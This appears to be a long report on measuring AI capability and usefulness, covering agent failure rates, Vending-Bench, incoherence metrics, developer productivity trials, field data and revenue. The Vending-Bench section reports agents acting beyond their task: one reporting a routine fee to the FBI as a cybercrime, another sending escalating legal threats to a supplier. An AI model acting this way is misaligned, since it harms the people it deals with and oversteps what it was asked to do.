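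An agent's measured failure rate can fall over time even when its failure rate on each task is constant. For someone delegating a long project, a falling rate therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent that survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, so that the agent's success rate halves with each hour of task length, and half are easy, so that it halves only every 16 hours. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks, 58% of two-hour tasks and 50% of three-hour tasks. It seems to fail 27% of the time in the first hour, 20% in the second and 14% in the third, because hard tasks account for most of the early failures and the longer tasks it completes are mostly easy. Its 80% horizon is 40 minutes and its 50% horizon is three hours, a ratio of 0.22. A wider spread of difficulty can lower the ratio further.

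Zhao proves more generally that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could produce any curve of METR's type that gives a ratio of a quarter or less. Both ratios for Opus 4.5 are below a quarter. The same curve could even come from failure rates that *rise* during each task, so no amount of more data of this kind would settle the question.

Repeated runs of the same tasks show how much the tasks differ. If an agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails on a given task, differences between tasks explain more of the overall pattern, and a falling failure rate explains less. Zhao used METR's repeated runs in this way and found no evidence that failure rates fall within tasks. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggest that failure rates rise within tasks, as they would if errors compounded.

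But that result disappeared in the newer release when he kept only the tasks METR had timed people on. Even the older result depends on assumptions he couldn't check, for example that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and that nobody chose which tasks to rerun based on how earlier runs had gone. A rising rate might also mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time.

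If errors compound, splitting a long job into parts and checking each one should help. If some tasks are too hard for the agent, the employer needs to know which ones. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to run the same task several times at each of several lengths, such as the first hour, the first two hours and the whole job.

### Keeping a business running

Time-horizon measurements use tasks with a clear end, but running a business requires an agent to act sensibly for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests this in a simulation where the work is deliberately easy. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. It must find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices, restock the machine and collect the cash. Language models write the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines sales from prices, variety, the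 weather and the day of the week, with some random variation.

A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, uses about 25 million tokens and takes 5 to 10 hours. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting its cash, the money still in the machine and unsold goods at their wholesale price. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, ran each model five times.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average share of the run before sales stopped |
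|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person, one attempt | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |

These models are old, and the test is now more useful as a record of how agents failed. The failures usually started when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. A person would have waited a few hours or checked again, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed, announced its closure and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly extreme legal threats over goods that had in fact arrived. In another run, o3-mini wrote its commands as ordinary text, so they never ran, and it kept doing this for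 about 1,300 messages.

Each step was well within these models' ability, so the test is a reasonable measure of coherence. In its best run, Sonnet tracked its stock, worked out average daily sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends.

Backlund and Petersson conclude, reasonably, that running out of memory can't be the whole reason the agents failed. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, though they could also save notes. Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days on average, but its sales stopped only after 102. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.17. With so few data points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so that figure proves little. Better evidence is that GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token memory than with a 10,000-token one.

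*AutoVend* (2026), which describes a later test of the same kind, reports that Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year and that its Arena version has several agents compete, each with one machine. A year leaves more time for small mistakes to accumulate. Competition makes the test more like a real market but also makes scores harder to compare, because an agent's profit now depends on how good its rivals are. Other researchers have built simulations of a supermarket and of online shops.

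Andon Labs has also moved from simulation to a real business, Andon Café, which Epoch AI describes as owned and operated by an AI agent. The café is Burnham's favourite attempt to test whether AI can do a messy, open-ended job. He expects more tests of this sort, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of traditional benchmarks.

A real café can reveal problems that no simulation includes, such as a broken coffee machine or an employee who disagrees with the manager. But its profit is a poor measure of the agent, because profit also depends heavily on location and rent, and some customers may come only because an AI runs the place. A case study would be more informative if successive models ran the same premises for equal periods and researchers recorded every decision that a person had to reverse.

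### Incoherence as inconsistency between attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define incoherence in a way that applies to ordinary benchmarks. They run a model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts. *Bias* is how far the average answer lies from the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers differ from each other. Incoherence is then the share of the error that comes from variance:

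incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose an agent should order 100 cans, and in three runs it orders 80, 90 and 100. The average is 90, so the squared bias is 100. The variance is about 67, and incoherence is 67/167, or 40%. Three orders of 90 would give 0%, because the agent makes the same mistake each time. Orders of 80, 100 and 120 would give 100%.

The team applied this to GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and a set of questions about AI safety, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. Incoherence was higher on questions that led models to reason for longer or take more actions. To check whether this was only because hard questions cause erratic answers, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than small ones on easy questions but less coherent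 on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging over several attempts reduced incoherence, as did a larger reasoning budget.

The paper, which has co-authors at Anthropic, concludes that if very capable systems mostly fail through variance, their failures will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For an employer, the same finding would mean that a failed long job is often worth retrying.

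One objection is that incoherence can rise when a model improves. On a single pass-or-fail test, a model with success rate *p* has an error of 1 − *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so its incoherence (variance divided by error) is exactly *p*. A model that improves from never passing the test to passing nine times in ten goes from 0% to 90% incoherent. The paper's SWE-bench score combines tests like this. Incoherence should therefore be read alongside total error, as should Rabanser and colleagues' consistency score, for much the same reason.

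This objection doesn't explain the comparison between long and short attempts, which had similar accuracy. But it is unclear in that comparison whether long reasoning leads a model astray or a model takes longer to finish because it has already gone astray.

A more basic difficulty for measuring work is that consistency between runs differs from coherence within a run. An agent that abandons its vending machine on day 18 of every run would count as perfectly coherent by this definition. An agent that finds three different good strategies in three runs might not count as coherent if the task has a single target answer. The measure also requires a target answer, and running a café doesn't have one.

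### Learning from earlier attempts

Employers expect new employees to make fewer mistakes by their third month. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests for similar improvement in AI using *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game in which players explore a wilderness and complete objectives. An experienced person needs two to four hours to play the part that the test uses. The AI plays it repeatedly, keeps notes between games and is told that only the last games will count.

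Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports the first results. In July, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about as well after 30 games as at the start. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when none are left. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and random play loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. The models also tried few decks, although the choice of deck can double the achievable score. An expert's written advice helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, though a more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

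That headline is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now calculates a learning score by taking the better of the last two games in a ten-game run and subtracting the better of two games played without practice. Learning scores were around zero or negative in July, but by October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3.

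This comparison is the most useful part of the test, because a high score alone doesn't show whether a model learned or was good from the start. Many employers could copy it by giving an agent ten similar jobs, with feedback and a place to keep notes, and comparing its results on the last two with those of a fresh copy that does only those two.

The learning scores are still imprecise. Epoch AI now runs each model only five times in its default setting. Changing how much text GPT-5.5 could hold before it had to summarise its history moved its score by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. That is as much as most leading models gained from practice. An outside audit found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers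 keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI's best human player had used the same trick, but Epoch has since banned the card because it let players avoid much of the planning that the test is meant to measure. The ban makes sense for a test of sustained play, but finding a shortcut that earlier models had missed is also a form of learning, and one that a business would normally welcome from an employee.

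### Why there is no agreed measure of coherence

Long runs are expensive, so researchers usually do too few to measure how often rare collapses happen. If an agent gets through five simulated businesses without derailing, its true rate of derailing could still be as high as 45%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, which is impossible with a real café. In simulation, at the original Vending-Bench's 25 million tokens per run, 59 runs would use about 1.5 billion tokens for one model and take 300 to 600 hours if done one after another.

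The score is a problem too, because profit depends on commercial skill, luck and strategy as well as coherence. Sonnet's run with the highest net worth did not end with the most cash, because the agent kept ordering goods when it already had plenty in storage. The score counted those goods at full wholesale value, whether or not the agent would ever have sold them. An agent could also score higher by giving up early than by continuing to trade badly. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and finished with $476, which was more than GPT-4o averaged while selling 258 items per run.

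*AutoVend* lists some ways to evaluate an agent beyond its final score, such as measuring partial progress or tracing gains and losses to particular actions. These help explain the results of one business, but there is no obvious way to compare a missed delivery in a shop with a forgotten requirement in a software project.

The share of a run during which the agent is still pursuing its goal is easier to compare across kinds of work. Vending-Bench comes close to measuring this by recording when sales stop, and the one person who tried it kept selling to the end. An agent that sold at a loss for a whole year would still get the highest score on this measure, so a second measure is needed for how well the agent did the work.

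## Comparing test results with use, productivity and revenue

If a benchmark tracks useful ability, people who switch to a higher-scoring model should get more done, and customers should be willing to pay for that model. Field evidence (data from actual use) can show whether this happens. It reflects conditions that test makers leave out, such as vague requests, impatient colleagues and time spent correcting the AI's mistakes.

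Field evidence arrives late because companies have to adopt a system, employees have to fit it into their work, and the rest of the organisation has to turn what they produce into something finished. By the time anyone has measured the result, newer models are usually on sale.

### How a fivefold gain shrinks

Suppose a project takes an employee 100 hours, and AI makes her five times as fast at the work that used to take 30 of them. Those 30 hours shrink to 6 and the other 70 stay the same, so the project now takes 76 hours. Overall, she is only 100/76, or about 1.3, times as fast. If AI speeds up a share *f* of a job by a factor *s*, then

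overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Making AI better at the same 30 hours of work would add little to the employee's output. Speeding up those hours tenfold makes the whole job 1.37 times as fast, and even completing them instantly raises that to only 1.43. Speeding up 60% of the job fivefold raises it to 1.9. Scores on a benchmark that tests only the original 30 hours of work could therefore keep rising while the employee's output barely changed.

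The average effect across a workforce is smaller still. If one employee in five works this way, total output rises by about 6%. AI can also add work to other parts of a project. Suppose 10 of the other 70 hours were spent on reviewing, and reviewing now takes 15 hours because there is more to check. The project then takes 81 hours, and the speed-up falls to 1.23 times.

### Trials of programmers with and without AI

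The most direct way to measure a gain in productivity is to let people use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, and forbid it on the rest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

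That trial is now dated, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were also working on code they already knew well. The more lasting lesson is that people can be badly wrong about whether AI is saving them time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (between a 38% cut and a 9% increase). For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut (between a 15% cut and a 9% increase). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task time in either group.

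METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more developers. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they struggled to say how long each task had taken.

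An invented example shows how much this selection could matter. A developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but only 2 with AI. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the total time from 80 hours to 44, or 45%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks for fear of having to do them by hand, the trial will show no effect.

The real bias is probably less extreme. A forum analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of about 6%, which rises to about 20% under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers. Selection may have affected the first trial too. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had withheld important or daunting tasks from the study because he didn't want to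 risk doing them without AI.

METR has since tried a design in which every participant uses AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants can't withhold tasks in this design. But the pilot measures only the gain from one model to the next, on one task with an easily measured result, so it has some of the same limitations as a benchmark.

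### What people say AI does for them

Surveys are much cheaper than trials. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced with it. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the value question was worded. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for extra tasks that are now quick but don't matter much. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon because AI makes it easy, even though the project doesn't need one.

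Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people answered tenfold or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The response rate to METR's emails was only about 2%, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

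The gap can be far larger inside an AI company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The company's benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. These are different quantities, since a company's progress also depends on computing power and on how well employees' work fits together. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which investigated the company for 11 weeks, treated the employees' answers as very weak evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's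 conclusions.

### When the user is a novice

Outside software, a model can do much better on its own than people do with its help. Researchers at Oxford ran a randomized trial, using models from 2024, in which members of the public read short medical scenarios and had to decide what might be wrong. When given the scenarios directly, the models usually named a relevant condition. But people who consulted the models did no better than people who used their usual sources, such as a search engine. Some didn't tell the model about important symptoms, and others didn't take up a correct suggestion.

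The models answered accurately on the test, but they were given a complete description of the case, which a patient may not know how to provide. Newer models may ask better questions, so the measured gap between the models' test results and those of novices using them may be out of date. Even so, a test score can't predict how well novices will do with a model unless novices take part in the test.

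### What happens to the extra code

Company records cover more people and longer periods than trials do, but companies don't assign AI to workers at random. The best recent case study is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for review).

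The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Not all of that increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, adjusting for company-wide changes each month. Their main estimate was that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

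The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though the target gave people a reason to split work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was much larger in newer code (44%) than in projects begun before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant), which fits METR's finding that AI helped little in mature projects.

The delay can be long even when conditions are good. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, yet the estimated effect of adoption was about 1.5 times at three and six months and reached 2 times only after nine. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure would miss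 many kinds of defect.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work beyond the pull request, which isn't yet a finished product. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

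| What they counted | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

A study that counted commits would therefore report a 180% gain, and one that counted releases, 30%. The team also found that developers were publishing more new apps overall in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

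Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by how poorly extra code substitutes for human effort at later stages, such as review. They put the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, where 0 would mean that no amount of code can make up for missing human effort. For one stage, with code *X*, human effort *H* and equal weights (chosen here for simplicity), that gives

output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

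If code and human effort both start at 1 and code rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it to 1.26.

Counting releases may understate the gain if each release now contains more. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, and it doesn't show whether the new apps go unused because they are poor or because people haven't found them yet.

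Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, fill part of that gap with internal records from 718 companies. After companies adopted coding agents, lines of code rose 30% and pull requests 23%, but the number of completed tasks and features did not rise significantly. The results rule out an increase of more than 12%. The researchers also found no sign that each task had become larger. Their estimated effects are smaller than those in the other studies, partly because they count a whole company as having adopted agents even if only some employees use them.

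The data in all three studies ended by spring 2026, so they don't cover the effects of models released since. All three found that AI raised the amount of code much more clearly than the amount of finished software.

### Usage, adoption and employment as indicators

Few organisations can run studies like these every quarter, so most people who follow AI progress rely on regularly published figures.

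| Indicator | What it can show early | What else moves it | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Which tasks people try, and how much of each they hand over | Price, marketing, orders from management, switching between products | AI developers, toolmakers, pollsters |
| Firm adoption | Spread from technology companies to other industries | Question wording, unused licences, employees' private use | Statistical agencies, consultancies |
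| Employment | Changes in hiring for exposed jobs, before total employment moves | Interest rates, earlier over-hiring, demand for the product | Statistical agencies, payroll companies, academics |
| Developers' revenue | New work that customers will pay for | Prices, subsidies, investment booms | The developers, the press |

**Usage data** show changes soonest. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by O\*NET task, so it can show a new use soon after it becomes common, though only among Anthropic's customers. Polls can include people who use other products or none. Epoch AI's polling finds that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. If they began handing over whole tasks, that would matter more than another rise in the number of users.

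Usage of a single product is a much weaker indicator of ability. In a survey by JetBrains (2026), which sells programming tools, the share of developers using OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% in January 2026 to 16% in May–July, while the share who had heard of it rose from 27% to 65%. Use of GitHub Copilot fell from 29% to 21% in a year, presumably because developers preferred other tools and not because Copilot had become worse.

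Heavy use doesn't guarantee much extra output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the US, but that this has raised programmers' output by only 3.6%.

**Firm adoption** figures come from surveys such as the US Census Bureau's, which regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. The Bureau has no commercial interest in the results, and its sample includes restaurants and builders as well as software companies. But a company counts as an adopter whether one employee uses a chatbot or agents do half the work. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, 95% of the companies Chen and Stratton studied had introduced coding agents by March 2026, but agents were responsible for only 10.8% of pull requests. Adoption rates are therefore most useful early on, before nearly every firm says yes and the measure saturates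 as a benchmark does.

**Employment** responds late, and its direction is hard to predict. If software becomes cheaper, a company might employ fewer programmers, or it might order more software and hire more of them. Chen and Stratton found no significant change that they could attribute to AI. Their estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in companies' total employment, but they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8% in engineering employment, so companies could have lost one engineering job in ten. Employment figures are therefore a poor way to tell whether this year's models are better than last year's.

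### The case for revenue

Some forecasters prefer to track revenue. Ege Erdil, who used to work at Epoch AI, has argued that economic measures like this are a better guide than benchmarks to how close AI is to doing most work. The argument is that customers judge the whole result when they decide what to pay. If a model is unreliable, handles vague requests badly or needs constant checking, they should pay less for it, even if no test has captured those faults. Revenue also covers every kind of work that people buy, weights it by what they pay and, unlike a benchmark score, has no maximum.

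It is also harder to fake over a long period. A developer can train a model on questions like those in a benchmark, but customers can stop using it if they find it doesn't help them.

Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026 provides figures confirmed by the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the revenue of the same half in 2025. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion and that customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much as they had then. Companies rarely spend so much more on something that doesn't help them, so this is good evidence that the models had become more useful.

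Revenue can also help readers judge how much a high score matters economically. Four quarters at that level would bring Anthropic about $46 billion, while US employers alone pay more than $10 trillion a year in wages. Anthropic is only one developer, and customers pay less for AI than the work is worth to them, but models that could replace most office workers would probably earn far more than $46 billion a year.

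Press reports often give *run-rate* revenue instead of booked revenue. A run rate takes revenue from a recent period, often about a month, and scales it up to a full year. Anthropic announced a run rate of $5 billion in August 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation*. That is close to the $4.585 billion it booked for the year, but only because rapid growth after August made up for a first half in which it booked just $1.163 billion. Run rates help show recent growth, but they shouldn't be put on the same chart as booked revenue. Figures from unnamed sources should be marked as unconfirmed.

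### What revenue misses

Revenue is price times quantity, and AI prices change quickly. If the price of a task falls by 90% and customers buy five times as many, revenue halves while the amount of useful work rises fivefold. Revenue can also rise much faster than output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on the Claude Code agent rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer grew by a factor of about 1.7, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold. The extra spending may still have been worthwhile, since $856 is small compared with a developer's monthly pay, but revenue growth would greatly exaggerate the growth in useful ability.

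A second objection is that developers sell below cost, using investors' money. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* puts Anthropic's computing costs for 2025 at $7.33 billion, well above its revenue. These costs don't prove that it subsidised its customers, because developers also use computing to train models. The objection has since weakened, at least for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was nearly twice its computing costs, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter.

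The investment boom is harder to rule out as a cause. Some of the biggest buyers of AI are technology companies funded by investors, and a fall in their share prices could cut AI revenue without making any model worse. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes growing doubts about whether AI spending will earn returns fast enough. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, and many of its large clients had no long-term contract.

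Revenue also lags behind ability, because customers have to test a system, approve it and learn to use it. This quarter's sales therefore partly reflect abilities that models gained months ago. Some abilities also matter before anyone sells them. Anthropic's employees described unreleased models as making them 12 times as productive. Those models had earned nothing directly from customers while employees were using them to help build their successors. A model's ability to break into computer systems could also cause great harm without ever adding to its developer's revenue.

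Revenue is therefore better than benchmarks for judging whether AI is already useful on a large scale, but not for comparing two new models or for early warning. It also can't yet be used to estimate ability, because nobody has established the link between revenue and index points that Burnham hopes for. A revenue measure for the whole field should combine several developers' figures, so that a customer switching between them doesn't look like progress. It should exclude what one AI company pays another for models it resells, to avoid counting the same work twice.

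### When high scores and field results disagree

A system may score well on tests but have weak effects in the field for at least three reasons. The test may not measure the work people do, too few people may have adopted the system, or a later stage of the work may be holding up the results. Each explanation requires different evidence and calls for a different response.

| Explanation | What to measure | What would support it |
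|---|---|---|
| Invalid test | Results when experienced users apply AI to the kind of task in the test | Little time saved, or colleagues reject much of the work |
| Slow adoption | Each user's output before and after starting, by months of use | Large and growing gains among users, but few users |
| Bottleneck elsewhere | Output and waiting time at every stage | More early output and longer queues, but no more finished work |

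In software, gains at the company in He and colleagues' study grew with months of use. Agents still produced only a tenth of the pull requests in Chen and Stratton's sample, so adoption was far from complete. Review was also a bottleneck. UA.News reports that the time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49% after companies introduced agents.

The same article reports that the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled and that comments per request rose by 35%, which suggests a problem with quality. A longer queue of equally good code would not by itself cause these increases. The agents may have been submitting worse code, or reviewers may have been checking code more closely when no colleague had written it. Worse code would fit METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

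A company can find out whether limited review capacity or poor code from the agents is the larger problem by giving extra reviewers to half of its teams, chosen at random, for three months. If those teams release much more software than the others, review was the bottleneck. If they mostly send more code back, the agents' work is the problem, and the company should trust the coding benchmarks less. If neither changes, the company should check how much the teams use the agents.

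Revenue can also grow quickly while test scores are low. In October 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, in a year when Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold. Both figures can be right, because the index counts only whole projects, while customers will also pay for help with part of one. This explanation is consistent with Epoch AI's polling on how people use AI at work.

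## Deciding whether a rising score shows real progress

The best score on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from 240 freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Better models are one explanation for a rise like this, but there are five others to rule out, and it makes sense to start with the easiest to check:

1. Chance: could two equally good systems have scored this far apart on a test of this size?
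2. A changed task set: did both systems attempt the same version of the test?
3. A changed harness: did they have the same tools, time and money?
4. Training aimed at the test: does the gain also appear on questions the developer couldn't have prepared for?
5. A distorted scale: does a point here represent as much improvement as a point elsewhere on the scale?

### Chance

In July, the Center for AI Safety reported automation rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which correspond to 15, 20 and 38 of the 240 projects. If two scores *s*₁ and *s*₂ came from independent samples of *n* projects each, the standard error of the difference between them would be

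√(*s*₁(1−*s*₁)/*n* + *s*₂(1−*s*₂)/*n*)

For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the standard error of the gap is about 2.4 points, which is more than the gap itself. Two equally good systems would often have a gap that large. For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the standard error is 3.0 points and the gap is 7.5, or about 2.5 standard errors. Equally good systems would have a gap that large only about once in 90 comparisons.

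Comparing two models project by project would be more precise. All three models attempted the same 240 projects, some of which are probably easy for every model and some too hard for all of them. Only the projects that one model passed and the other failed help to distinguish the two.

The July announcement gives only the total number of projects each model passed, so outsiders can't calculate how often chance would produce gaps this large. In the case most favourable to Opus 4.8, it passed all 15 projects that GPT-5.5 passed and five more. If the models were equally good, one or the other would win all five about 6% of the time, so some doubt would remain about which is better. If they had only 10 passes in common, the split would be 10 to 5, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 30% of the time. The evidence for Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is much stronger.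 Even if Fable 5 shared only half of Opus 4.8's passes, the split would be 28 to 10, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 200 times.

Graders also add some noise. Scale Labs decides whether a project passes by a majority vote of three evaluators and reports 94.4% agreement. Disagreement on the other 5.6% would affect about 13 projects, more than the five that separate GPT-5.5 from Opus 4.8. A different panel might decide some of those 13 the other way.

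Headlines also tend to report the record score, which rises with the number of models tested. Suppose several equally good models, each with a true success rate of 80%, take a 200-question test. The best of five will score about 83% on average, and the best of ten about 84%. Retesting the record holder on new questions removes this bias.

### Changed tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. But the first score came from 50 problems and the second from a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

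The correction can't explain most of the rise, even in the worst case. Suppose that 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty, and that the leading model of 2025 had solved all of them without getting credit. Its score should then have been 47% instead of 5%, which is still 50 points below Astra's. A correction of this size could easily explain a smaller rise, such as one from 30% to 45%.

Where the gain is smaller, the best method is to test the same models on both versions of the benchmark. METR did this in January 2026, when it replaced its suite of 170 tasks with the current 228 and re-estimated the 50% time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and an early GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither model had changed. GPT-5's horizon is 16 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. Comparing GPT-4's old value with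 GPT-5's new one would give a ratio of 25, which is wrong for both suites.

Composite indices are also revised. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July that seven more benchmarks had been added to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on the index's new Bayesian method, dated 4 November. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0 in one edition of the index, but GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1 in a later one. Anyone who plots the index over time should take every value from the same edition.

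### Changed harnesses

On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of interactive environments that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing context, the text the model can draw on at any moment.

Both scores are useful. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, while 99.9% is closer to what a customer who uses OpenAI's features might get. But if a chart put Astra's 99.9% next to an older model's score on the standard harness, 37 points of the apparent progress would come from the harness.

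The earlier section on tests of paid work recommended asking for an old model's score in the new set-up. One old model may not be enough, because new testing software can help some models and hinder others. METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old testing software and with the new. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Many of these shifts could be noise, but a task-by-task comparison found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software.

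### Training aimed at the test

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. For example, a developer that wants a high score on a bug-fixing benchmark can train its model on thousands of similar bugs. The model may really become better at fixing such bugs, but its score is now weaker evidence of broad programming skill. A model that hadn't practised for the test would have needed that broader skill to score as well.

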